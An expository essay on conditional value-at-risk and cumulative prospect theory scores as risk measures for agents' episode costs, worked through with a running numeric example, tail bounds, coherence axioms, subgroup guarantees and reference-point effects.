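# What CVaR limits and prospect-theory scores guarantee about the worst outcomes

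## Costs, tails and the two measures

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, so that people can compare two plans or put a limit on one. The most familiar is the mean, but a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same mean. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by trial and error against a reward or a cost, have therefore borrowed other measures. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) surveys several of them. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) comes from finance, where it grew out of dissatisfaction with a cruder measure that banks and regulators already used for portfolio losses. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) comes from the psychology of choice, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) developed it to describe how people actually choose between gambles.

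Both measures start from a random cost, a quantity that is unknown in advance and preferably small. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) is motivated by stormwater tanks, and its cost is the greatest height the water reaches above its desired level during a run. For an artificial agent, the cost C belongs to one episode, a complete run from start to finish, and might be money lost or hours of outage.

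Most of the arithmetic uses one small example. An agent's episode costs 0 with probability 0.90, 20 (a mishap) with probability 0.09 and 300 (a disaster) with probability 0.01. The mean cost is 4.8, which is not close to the cost of any single episode. Mishaps contribute 1.8 of that mean and disasters contribute 3.

The mean still has an operational meaning, because it is the result of running many episodes, adding up the costs and dividing by the number of episodes. Some risk measures are harder to interpret, and Chapman and colleagues prefer CVaR partly for this reason. They note that the classical exponential utility measure, which passes costs through an exponential curve before averaging, has a parameter that is hard to interpret precisely, and that this limits its use where a system has specific safety requirements. CVaR is the average cost over a stated fraction of the worst cases.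 Their comparison does not include CPT scores.

### VaR and CVaR

The tail fraction α is the share of worst outcomes, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Finance often labels the same tail "95%", and notation differs between the original papers. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) uses α for the 0.95, while *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) uses α for the worst fraction but counts profits instead of costs, which flips the signs.

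Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which the worst α of outcomes begins:

VaR(α) = the smallest c for which P(C ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, VaR(0.05) is 20 because the probability of a cost of 0 is 0.90, which is below 0.95, and the probability of a cost of 20 or less is 0.99. Acerbi and Tasche describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases, and they find it strange that this is what people in finance ask about most. If the disaster cost 30,000 instead of 300, VaR(0.05) would still be 20.

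They propose asking for the average loss in the worst cases instead, and the answer to that is CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. One way to write it is as an average of VaR over every tail fraction from 0 up to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

In the example, VaR(u) is 300 for u below 0.01 and 20 for u from 0.01 to 0.10. The integral from 0 to 0.05 is 300 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.04 = 3.8, and dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of 76. Averaging recorded costs also gives 76. If 1,000 episodes match the probabilities exactly, the worst 50 consist of ten that cost 300 and forty that cost 20, and the average of those 50 costs is 76.

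*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proves that this procedure works for real samples, whose frequencies never match the probabilities exactly. If the episodes are independent draws from one distribution and the average loss is finite, the average of the worst α of the sample converges to CVaR with probability 1 as the sample grows. The sampled VaR may not converge. In the example at α = 0.10, the average of the worst tenth converges to 48, but the sampled VaR keeps switching between 0 and 20 however many episodes one collects, because exactly 10% of the probability lies at 20 or above.

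Rockafellar and Uryasev give a second formula, which looks less natural and is much more useful for computation:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over all s of { s + (1/α) × E[max(C − s, 0)] }.

The variable s can be read as an amount set aside for every episode, with any excess cost above s multiplied by 1/α (20, when α = 0.05). If s = 0, the total is 4.8/0.05 = 96. If s = 20, only the disaster exceeds it, by 280 with probability 0.01, and the total is 20 + 2.8/0.05 = 76. If s = 100, the total is 140. The minimum is at s = 20, which is VaR, and the total there, 76, is CVaR, so a single minimisation produces both. No s gives a total below CVaR, so finding one s with a total of at most d is enough to show that CVaR is at most d. Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that the expression is convex in s, so any local minimum is a global one, and that it is jointly convex in s and the decision if the cost is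 convex in the decision.

Working out what a CVaR below d implies about the worst outcomes takes more care than defining CVaR.

### The shortcut that gives 48

Many descriptions of CVaR shorten the definition to the average cost, given that the cost is at least VaR. Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, for instance, describe it as the average cost given that the cost takes sufficiently large values. The shorter version agrees with the definition when no single cost value has positive probability.

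The shortcut and the true CVaR differ when many episodes have the same cost. In the example, 10% of episodes cost at least 20, so the shortcut includes an extra 5% of episodes, all of them mild. It gives an average of (20 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.01)/0.10 = 48, well below the true 76. Replacing "at least" with "more than" gives 300, which is too high, because only the disasters cost more than 20.

The correct calculation averages over exactly the worst 5%, which consists of all of the 1% at 300 and four of the nine percentage points at 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this as splitting the atom of probability at VaR. Four fifths of the tail lies at 20 and one fifth at 300, so the average is again 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 300 = 76.

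The shortcut also responds badly to changes in the tail fraction.

| Tail fraction α | VaR | Average of all costs at or above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 48 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 48 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 48 | 76 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 4.8 | 48 |

CVaR falls continuously from 300 to 48 as the tail widens. The shortcut stays at 48 for every α from 0.01 to just under 0.10. It then drops to 4.8, the plain mean, because VaR has fallen to 0 and the average now includes every episode.

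This matters for agents because a cost that is exactly zero whenever nothing goes wrong has a lumpy distribution, as does any finite set of recorded episodes. The names add to the confusion. Rockafellar and Uryasev's earlier paper, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gives "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for CVaR. Their 2002 paper distinguishes the three, which come to 280, 300 and 48 respectively in the example, so it is worth asking for the formula behind any figure reported under one of these names.

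### The CPT score

A CPT score applies to gains and losses, measured from a reference point that counts as neither. Let X be the outcome on that scale, positive for gains and negative for losses. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as the difference of two integrals:

score = ∫ w⁺(P(v⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(v⁻(X) > z)) dz, with z running from 0 to infinity in both.

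The first integral covers gains and the second covers losses. The functions v⁺ and v⁻ turn the size of a gain or a loss into felt value; v⁺ is zero below the reference point and v⁻ is zero above it. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ reweight probabilities. The mean of any quantity that is never negative equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds z, and CPT replaces that probability with a reweighted one. If w⁺ and w⁻ leave the probabilities unchanged and felt value equals actual size, the score is the mean. Prashanth and colleagues remark that suitable weighting functions will also reproduce VaR and CVaR, so the two families overlap.

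Tversky and Kahneman chose a power curve for the value function:

v⁺(x) = x^b for a gain of x, and v⁻(−x) = λ × x^b for a loss of x.

An exponent b below 1 means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The factor λ, when it is above 1, makes losses count for more than gains of the same size. For the weighting function they used

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g),

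with one exponent g for gains and another for losses. When g is below 1, and not too small, the curve raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones.

The standard parameter values come from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven, more closely spaced, narrowed down the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount worth as much to that student as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curves to each student's answers separately. The median estimates were b = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, and g = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about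 4%, and a 50% chance as about 45%.

The experiment does not support treating these four numbers as constants of human nature, as engineers often do when they copy them. The students received a flat fee, so their choices had no financial consequences, though Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that real stakes change little. Tversky and Kahneman offered the estimates as a compact description of their data and put more trust in the qualitative pattern. They judged the weighting curve a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, a range that excludes the disaster in the running example, which has a probability of 0.01. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

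A dice game from the same paper shows how the weights work when there are only a few outcomes. You roll a die and receive that many dollars if the number is even, or pay that many if it is odd. The worst loss, $5, has probability 1/6 and gets the weight w⁻(1/6), about 0.23. The next worst, $3, gets the weight added by including it with the $5 loss, w⁻(1/3) − w⁻(1/6), which is about 0.12. By the same rule, the $1 loss gets about 0.10. The weights for gains are calculated the same way, starting from the best outcome. An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability, and the extremes on both sides get the most. With the 1992 median parameters, the gains contribute about 1.64 and the losses about −3.08, for a score of −1.44. A person with those parameters would turn the game down, even though it pays 50 cents on average.

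Scoring a cost requires a reference point. If that point is a cost of zero, every positive cost is a loss, so the gains integral is zero and the score measures only losses, with larger scores being worse. The score must also be finite. Prashanth and colleagues show that a quantity with a finite mean can still have an infinite CPT integral if the weighting function raises small probabilities steeply enough.

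### The coherence axioms

In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet. A measure that meets all four is called coherent. For costs, Rajabi and colleagues state the conditions as follows.

- Monotonicity: if one plan never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to the cost of every episode raises the risk by exactly that amount.
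- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs taken together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last of these. Suppose two hazards never strike in the same episode, and each costs 100 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05 each has a VaR of 0, since each strikes in fewer than 5% of episodes. But one or the other strikes in 8% of episodes, so the VaR of their total cost is 100. A team that checked the VaR of each hazard separately would miss this risk. CVaR is 80 for each hazard and 100 for the two combined, which is less than the sum of 160.

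CVaR is coherent, and its subadditivity follows from the sorting procedure. Over the 5% of episodes with the worst combined cost, neither hazard can average more than it does over its own worst 5%, so the combined average cannot exceed the sum of the two separate ones. This argument requires the groups to be the same size, so it fails for the shortcut.

Acerbi and Tasche argue that an incoherent measure should not be called a "risk measure" at all. Rajabi and colleagues, who use the CPT score, say that it is not coherent. With the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero, a certain cost of 10 has a loss-only score of about 17, whereas a coherent measure would give 10. Doubling every cost multiplies the score by 2^0.88, or about 1.84, whereas a coherent measure would double. I would not read much into this failure alone, because Tversky and Kahneman wanted to describe how people choose,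 not to set bank capital. They did keep monotonicity, which the original 1979 version of prospect theory could violate. They gave up proportionality on purpose, because they thought people are less sensitive to each further dollar the farther they are from the reference point.

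## What a limit on CVaR certifies

Suppose a developer can show that an agent's CVaR at tail fraction α is at most d. This limit guarantees several things about the worst episodes, whatever the shape of the cost distribution, though a few of the guarantees also require that costs are never negative. They all concern the true probabilities of one episode's cost and don't cover the error in estimating CVaR from recorded episodes. In the running example, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is exactly 76, so setting d = 76 shows how close each guarantee is to the true value.

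### The average and the frequency

By definition, the limit guarantees that the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of at most 76. Over 1,000 episodes that match the probabilities exactly, the worst 50 have a total cost of at most 3,800, which is 3.8 for each of the 1,000. This 3.8 is αd, the most that the worst 5% of episodes can add to the mean cost. In the example, disasters add 3 and the mishaps in the tail add the remaining 0.8.

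CVaR never rises as the tail widens, so the same limit holds at every larger tail fraction. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, so the mean cannot exceed 76 (it is actually 4.8). The limit is looser for narrower tails. If no cost is negative, the total cost of the worst 1% of episodes cannot exceed that of the worst 5%, which include them. The average cost of the worst 1% is therefore at most five times 76, or 380 (it is actually 300).

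A CVaR limit of d also means that the probability of a cost above d is at most α. In the example, d is 76 and α is 5%. If 5% or more of episodes had costs above 76, the worst 5% would all be such episodes, so their average would exceed the limit. Only the disaster costs more than 76, and its probability is 1%.

Limiting the probability of exceeding a given cost does not limit the CVaR. If the disaster cost 30,000 instead of 300, still only 1% of episodes would cost more than 76, but the CVaR would be 6,016. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, train agents under a limit on this probability. They treat a CVaR limit as a "safe approximation" of the probability limit because every agent that meets the CVaR limit also meets the probability limit, though some agents meet only the probability limit.

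Their own method is even more cautious. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large cost from the mean and variance alone. The running example has a mean of 4.8 and a variance of about 913, so the inequality guarantees only that at most 5% of episodes cost more than about 136.5. CVaR gives the same guarantee at 76, and VaR gives it at 20. Tangri and Calliess accept the extra caution because they find that estimates of CVaR become unstable when the permitted probability is very small. A CVaR limit is stricter than necessary for someone who cares only about how often costs pass a threshold, but it also gives some control over how far past the threshold they go.

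### How often very large costs can occur

Take a threshold t above d, and let p be the probability of a cost of t or more. We already know that fewer than α of episodes cost more than d, so all of the episodes costing t or more belong to the worst α. Together they use at least p × t of the budget. The rest of the tail uses at least zero, provided that no cost is negative. It follows that p × t is at most αd, or

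P(C ≥ t) ≤ αd/t, for every t above d.

At t = 300, this bound is 3.8/300, or about 1.27%, while the true probability is 1%. Markov's inequality, the standard bound, uses the mean instead of αd and gives 4.8/300, or 1.6%. The CVaR bound is tighter here because it leaves out the mishaps outside the worst 5%.

The remaining error comes from the mishaps inside the tail, which the bound treats as having zero loss. Anyone who also knows the VaR can correct for this, since every episode in the tail has a loss of at least the VaR. The bound becomes α(d − VaR)/(t − VaR), which is 0.05 × 56/280, or exactly 1%.

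This bound cannot be improved without knowing the VaR. An agent whose episodes cost t with probability αd/t, and nothing otherwise, has a CVaR of exactly d and reaches the bound. A CVaR limit of 76 therefore allows a cost of 1,000 in 0.38% of episodes, or a cost of 10,000 in 0.038%. The permitted probability falls only in inverse proportion to the cost, so the limit may be too weak for an organisation that regards one loss of 10,000 as much worse than ten losses of 1,000.

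The formula can fail when some costs are negative, as when gains count as negative costs. For example, a trading agent might earn 3,620 in 96% of episodes and lose 1,000 in the other 4%. Its worst 5% of episodes consist of all the losses and one percentage point of the gains, so their average cost is (1,000 × 0.04 − 3,620 × 0.01)/0.05 = 76. From that average, the formula would put the frequency of a 1,000 loss at no more than 0.38%, less than a tenth of the true 4%. The bound is wrong because the gains in the worst 5% offset most of the losses there. The simpler statement about frequency still holds, because 4% is below 5%.

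### Groups of episodes

If a particular group of episodes, such as those that involve one customer or one language, makes up at least α of all episodes, its average cost is at most d. Acerbi and Tasche prove this for any event whose probability is at least α. To see why, suppose a group makes up exactly 5% of episodes. If we swap its members, one at a time, for costlier episodes outside the group, its average never falls, and we end with the worst 5% of all episodes, whose average is at most 76. A larger group's average is no higher than that of its costliest members, and the same limit applies to enough of those members to make up 5% of all episodes.

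So a customer who accounts for 8% of episodes has an average cost of at most 76, even if every disaster falls on that customer. (In the example, knowing the full distribution lowers this maximum to 55.) The same limit covers every other group of that size, including groups no one has thought to check. It does not cover a customer with only 2% of episodes, who could average as much as 160 in the example. If we know only d and that costs are non-negative, the best bound on this customer's average is 3.8/0.02 = 190.

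Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use this property to test prediction models. They choose attributes that matter, such as age and race, and estimate the model's average error for each combination of them. They then find the highest average error over all subpopulations that make up at least α of the data, which equals the CVaR of those estimated averages. Their motivating example is a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone, so checking each attribute separately would miss the patients for whom the model is least accurate. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to 5%, the smallest such group's share of the data.

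Li and colleagues also do the calculation in reverse. They fix the highest acceptable average and find the smallest share α at which the worst group still meets it, which they call a certificate of robustness. In the running example, if the highest acceptable average is 100, this share is 3.5%, so every group with at least 3.5% of episodes averages 100 or less. The share may be easier to explain to outsiders than a CVaR, because it is the size below which a group's average is no longer guaranteed to be acceptable.

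The worst group's average cost depends heavily on which attributes can define a group. Suppose that twenty customers each account for 5% of episodes and all face the same mixture of outcomes, with an average cost of 4.8. If only the customer's identity can define a group, the worst group averages 4.8. If any feature of an episode can define a group, the worst group averages 76. The lower figure is a sound guarantee for each customer, but not for a group defined by whatever unrecorded condition causes the disasters.

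Records can also be too coarse for any group's average to reach the limit. If the log in the running example shows only the cost of each episode, the worst group with a share of at least 5% is all the mishaps and disasters together, which average 48. Reaching 76 requires including only some of the mishaps, as the definition of CVaR does, and nothing in the log distinguishes those mishaps from the rest. Acerbi and Tasche show that this gap disappears once the records are fine enough to split the mishaps. The limit of 76 therefore still holds if someone later discovers that, say, the time of day separates some mishaps from others, whereas a limit of 48 might not.

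### Changes in the probabilities

Looking only at a group that makes up 5% of episodes is the same as multiplying the probability of each episode in the group by 20 and setting all the others to zero. A CVaR limit keeps the mean cost at or below d under this and every other reweighting that multiplies no episode's probability by more than 1/α. This matters whenever conditions in use differ from conditions in testing, as they usually do.

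The result rests on what mathematicians call the dual formula for CVaR, which Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, set out as follows:

CVaR(α) = the maximum of E[ξC] over all weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The new distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight ξ. The requirement E[ξ] = 1 makes the new probabilities add up to one, and E[ξC] is the mean cost under them.

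The proof that no such mean exceeds CVaR takes one line, given the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For any number s,

E[ξC] = s + E[ξ(C − s)] ≤ s + (1/α) × E[max(C − s, 0)].

The inequality holds because ξ lies between 0 and 1/α, so replacing C − s by its positive part and ξ by 1/α cannot lower the total. The right-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise over s, and its minimum is CVaR. One reaches the maximum by giving the worst outcomes the full weight of 1/α until the new probabilities add up to one.

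In the example, the cap of 20 lets the disaster's probability rise from 1% to 20%. Mishaps take the remaining 80%, roughly nine times their original share, and no episode goes well. The mean cost is then 0.20 × 300 + 0.80 × 20 = 76. Under a milder shift, in which disasters become ten times as likely and mishaps twice as likely, the mean cost is 33.6, well below 76.

This guarantee is strong but has gaps. A factor of 20 is large for a change in the weather or in the mix of customers, but an opponent who can trigger a failure at will can exceed it. Someone who learns how to cause the disaster in half of all episodes multiplies its probability by 50, which raises the mean cost to at least 150. A kind of failure that is missing from the probability model has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. The guarantee also covers only the mean under the new distribution,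 not its CVaR. With disasters at 20%, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 300, which exceeds the original limit.

A smaller tail fraction α protects against larger shifts. At α = 0.01, the cap is 100 and the CVaR in the example is 300. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes the same trade-off using the set of distributions an agent must guard against. As α falls, this set grows and CVaR moves toward the worst outcome the model allows.

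### Different tails with the same CVaR

None of these guarantees sets a maximum cost or fixes how costs are spread within the tail. An agent with a cost of 76 in 5% of episodes has a CVaR of 76, and so does an agent with a cost of 3,800 in 0.1% of episodes, because both use up the budget of 3.8. The two agents also have the same mean, 3.8, and the same VaR, 0. An organisation that can absorb a loss of 76 every day but would not survive a loss of 3,800 cannot tell them apart by any of these three numbers.

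| Cost of an episode | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 every time | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 76 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 3.8 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Running example | 4.8 | 76 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,800 in 0.1%, otherwise 0 | 3.8 | 76 | 380 | 3,800 |
| 380,000 in 0.001%, otherwise 0 | 3.8 | 76 | 380 | 3,800 |

All five agents pass a limit of 76 at α = 0.05. The limit also guarantees little about ordinary episodes, since the agent in the top row passes with a cost of 76 in every episode.

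In finance, *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) likewise notes that CVaR improves on VaR but cannot distinguish between different tails with the same mean. In *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020) propose setting a separate threshold for the CVaR at every tail fraction. Their measure is the smallest amount of capital that would bring all the CVaRs within their thresholds. If the thresholds are 76 at α = 0.05 and 300 at α = 0.01, the running example meets both without added capital. The agent with the rare cost of 3,800 has a CVaR of 380 at α = 0.01, so it needs 80 in added capital.

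The last two rows of the table agree at all three tail fractions, although one disaster is a hundred times as large as the other. This can happen with any finite list of thresholds, because the list has none below its smallest tail fraction. Only thresholds that stay bounded as α approaches zero set a maximum loss. Burzoni and colleagues pay special attention to thresholds taken from the CVaRs of a benchmark loss, which avoids having to choose a number for each tail fraction. For instance, one could require that, at every tail fraction, a new agent's CVaR be no higher than that of the system it replaces. Alexander, Laudagé and Sass (2024), in *Risk measures based on target risk profiles*, start from the same worry that averaging can conceal risk in the tail, and extend the method to families of measures other than CVaR.

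### The case for CVaR's interpretability

Despite these gaps, engineers have reasons to choose CVaR for a safety requirement. In their work on stormwater tanks, Chapman and colleagues note that α is easy to interpret and that CVaR summarizes the part of the distribution where the rare and harmful outcomes lie. They want a middle way between two older approaches to safety. Planning for the worst conceivable disturbance can make a controller too cautious, while the probability of overflow doesn't measure how much water would escape. A designer can use the average peak level over the worst storms to size the pipes downstream.

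Most of their argument compares CVaR with other measures. One such measure is exponential utility, which is commonly written as (1/k) × log E[exp(kC)], where a larger k means more aversion to risk. In the running example, it is about 19 with k = 0.01 and about 81 with k = 0.02. Both numbers are sensitive to the disaster, but neither is defined as the average cost of a set of episodes, and it is hard to see how a regulator would argue for one value of k over the other. With CVaR, the regulator would be choosing whether to look at the worst 5% or the worst 1% of episodes.

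A recursive risk measure works backward from the last step. It applies a measure to that step's cost, adds the cost of the step before, and applies a measure again, continuing until it reaches the first step. Chapman and colleagues find the nested result hard to interpret. They consider the mean plus a multiple of the variance a rule of thumb for how likely and how severe the bad outcomes are. They also find spectral measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions, less intuitive than a single CVaR.

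They concede that VaR has a clear meaning, but they object that it ignores everything beyond the threshold and is not subadditive. Their position is reasonable, though it means that interpretability alone is not a reason to choose CVaR over VaR. It also leaves open how CVaR compares with a CPT score.

Majumdar and Pavone reach a similar preference from axioms in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit money against the costs the robot may cause, and they ask what rules a sensible deposit should follow. They assume costs are measured in money. They add two axioms to the four coherence axioms. The first is that if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits, because neither offsets the other. The second is that two robots with the same distribution of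 costs should require the same deposit.

Popular alternatives break these rules. Majumdar and Pavone consider two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances, one with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second never has a lower cost, yet the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimising that sum would pick the second. Their example for VaR has three outcomes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion. At α = 0.3 the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot minimising VaR would pick the option with the ten-billion loss. CVaR avoids both mistakes. The two controllers have equal CVaRs at any tail fraction up to 0.75, and the first has the lower CVaR above that. The option with the ten-billion loss has the higher CVaR at every tail fraction.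 Majumdar and Pavone also note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

CVaR is only one of the measures that satisfy all six axioms. These measures are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions, ranging from the plain mean to the worst case, so someone still has to choose the weights. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that the two axioms about combining costs make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot's cost might add a penalty for leaning to a penalty for looking away from its target, and the robot cannot do one task without the other. The deposit is also easy to misread, because a deposit of 76 in the running example would pay for any mishap but for only about a quarter of a disaster.

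A CVaR limit on all episodes protects every large enough group of them, but an agent can meet the limit on each group and still exceed it overall. This is a problem for anyone who reviews an agent in stages. Suppose half of all episodes follow the running example and the other half cost exactly 76 each. Both kinds have a CVaR of 76 at α = 0.05, so an inspector who knows which kind is coming will approve the agent either way. But the worst 5% of all episodes consist of half a percentage point of disasters and four and a half points at 76. They average 98.4, so an inspector who assesses the agent before knowing the kind will reject it.

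Majumdar and Pavone call this a failure of time consistency and recommend the recursive construction instead. Here it would give 76, which agrees with the assessment of the inspector who already knows the kind of episode. But 76 is no longer the average of the worst 5% of any set of outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge this drawback, which is also why Chapman and colleagues avoid recursive measures. We seem to have to choose between a measure that is consistent over time and one that people can interpret. For a limit that others will have to check, the interpretable measure seems better, provided that everyone assesses it from the same starting point.

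### The gap between VaR and CVaR

Simeone suggests reading VaR and CVaR together. He treats VaR as a certified level of performance that an agent fails to meet in a fraction α of cases. VaR fixes how often failure occurs but doesn't measure how severe it is. The gap between VaR and CVaR measures how much worse than the certified level the agent can expect to do when it fails. Simeone works with utilities, where low values are bad, so for costs the gap is CVaR minus VaR.

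When costs have a continuous distribution, as Simeone assumes, the CVaR is exactly the average cost of the episodes that cost more than the VaR. For example, suppose the chance of a cost above c is exp(−c/10). At α = 0.05, the VaR is about 30 and the CVaR is about 40, so one episode in twenty costs more than about 30, and those episodes cost about 40 on average.

In the running example, the gap between CVaR and VaR is 76 − 20 = 56. This is the average excess over VaR across the worst 5% of episodes, including the mishaps, whose excess is zero. Only the disasters, which make up 1% of all episodes, cost more than 20, and they exceed it by 280. In general, the gap equals (1/α) × E[max(C − VaR, 0)], so it combines how often costs exceed VaR with how far they exceed it. A developer whose costs cluster at a few values should therefore report the probability of exceeding VaR alongside the gap. Here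 that probability is 1%, so the average excess among episodes that exceed VaR is 56 × 0.05/0.01 = 280.

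## What a prospect-theoretic score states

CVaR describes the cost of an agent's worst episodes. A CPT score uses the same outcomes and probabilities to describe how a person with given attitudes would feel about facing them. The running example contains only losses and neutral outcomes when the reference point is a cost of zero, so the calculation needs only three of the 1992 median parameters: b = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and, for losses, g = 0.69.

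### From three outcomes to a sure loss

The decision weights are calculated starting from the worst outcome. A cost of 300 has a probability of 0.01, so its weight is w(0.01), or about 0.040. A cost of 20 or more has a probability of 0.10, and w(0.10) is about 0.170. The weight of the mishap, which costs 20, is the difference, about 0.130. The value function converts a loss of 300 into 2.25 × 300^0.88, or about 340, and a loss of 20 into about 31.

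| Cost | Probability | Decision weight | Felt value | Weight × felt value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.0397 | −340.4 | −13.5 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.1305 | −31.4 | −4.1 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.8299 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | | −17.6 |

Disasters account for 77% of the score, 62.5% of the mean cost, and 79% of the CVaR at α = 0.05.

No episode costs 17.6, and neither does any average of episodes. The score is in units of felt value, which depend on the exponent b. If the costs are in dollars, switching to cents changes the score from −17.6 to about −1,013. To get back to money, we look for the sure loss x that has the same score:

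2.25 × x^0.88 = 17.6, so x = 7.82^(1/0.88), or about 10.4.

This is the certainty equivalent, and it equals 1,036 cents. The factor λ multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels, so the certainty equivalent of a gamble with no gains doesn't depend on loss aversion.

The certainty equivalent gives the score an operational meaning in terms of a person's choices. Suppose someone with these parameters must either bear the cost of the next episode or pay a fixed fee to avoid it. They would pay any fee below about 10.4, which is more than twice the mean cost of 4.8, and refuse any higher fee. The students in the 1992 experiment made choices of this kind. However, two agents with the same score can have different worst episodes. An agent whose cost is 10.4 in every episode has the same score as the running example, but its CVaR is 10.4 instead of 76. This example does not settle whether a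 score can still limit the tail.

The value function and the weighting function move the certainty equivalent in opposite directions. A loss of 300 feels only about 11 times as bad as a loss of 20, although it is 15 times as large. A person who felt losses this way but weighted outcomes by their actual probabilities would pay 3.2 to avoid the gamble, less than its mean loss. Overweighting the two rare outcomes raises that to 10.4, so all of the person's caution about the agent comes from the weighting function.

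### Moving the reference point

Suppose each harmless episode now earns 60 instead of counting as neutral, while mishaps still lose 20 and disasters still lose 300. The gain has a probability of 0.90, and the weighting function for gains (g = 0.61) gives it a weight of about 0.712. Its felt value is 60^0.88, or about 36.7, so the gains contribute about 26.1. Subtracting 17.6 for the losses leaves a score of about +8.5.

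Now suppose the owner comes to regard 60 as the normal result. The money is the same, but a harmless episode is neutral again, a mishap is a loss of 80, and a disaster is a loss of 360. The score is then about −29.7.

Moving the reference point from zero to the norm of 60 lowers the agent's score but raises its certainty equivalent. The score of +8.5 is worth a sure gain of 11.4, which is very little for a gamble that earns 49.2 on average. The score of −29.7 is worth a sure loss of 18.8 from 60, which leaves the owner with 41.2. An owner who counts from zero would accept a sure 30 in place of the agent, because 30 is more than 11.4. An owner who counts from 60 would keep the agent, because accepting 30 means a sure loss of 30, which is worse than a sure loss of 18.8.

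Loss aversion explains about half of the gap between the two owners' valuations, 11.4 and 41.2. For the owner who counts from zero, the sure amount is a gain, while the agent's losses are multiplied by λ = 2.25. For the owner who counts from 60, the sure amount is also a loss, so λ cancels as before. The reversal would occur even without loss aversion (λ = 1). The owner who counts from zero would then value the agent at about 27.2, still below the sure 30, because the weighting function treats a 90% chance of a gain as about 71%. Measuring costs from 60 instead of zero doesn't change how CVaR ranks the options, because it adds 60 to the CVaR of each one, including the agent's, which rises from 76 to 136.

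People seem to respond to the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to compare two gambles, each with even chances. One paid $50 or lost $20. The other lost $50 in the bad case, and the students stated how much it would have to pay in the good case to be as attractive as the first. The median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more to make up for losing $30 more. With $70 added to every amount, so that neither gamble could lose money, they wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference.

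The theory has no rule for finding the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman treat the framing of a choice as a stage before valuation, and they acknowledge that no formal theory of it exists. For an agent, the reference point could be a cost of zero, last year's average cost, the budget, or the cost of the human team the agent replaces. Anyone who reports a CPT score has picked a reference point, and the score is hard to interpret without knowing which one.

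### Rare losses and likely losses

In the 1992 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman found what they call a fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk. The pattern appears in the median sure amounts that the students treated as equal to a gamble on $100.

| Gamble | 5% chance (average $5) | 95% chance (average $95) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $100 | $14 | $78 |
| Lose $100 | $8 | $84 |

The students valued a small chance of a gain at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less. They were cautious about unlikely losses, and would pay $8 to escape a risk that costs $5 on average. When a loss was likely, they took risks, and would rather face a 95% chance of losing $100 than pay $90 for certain.

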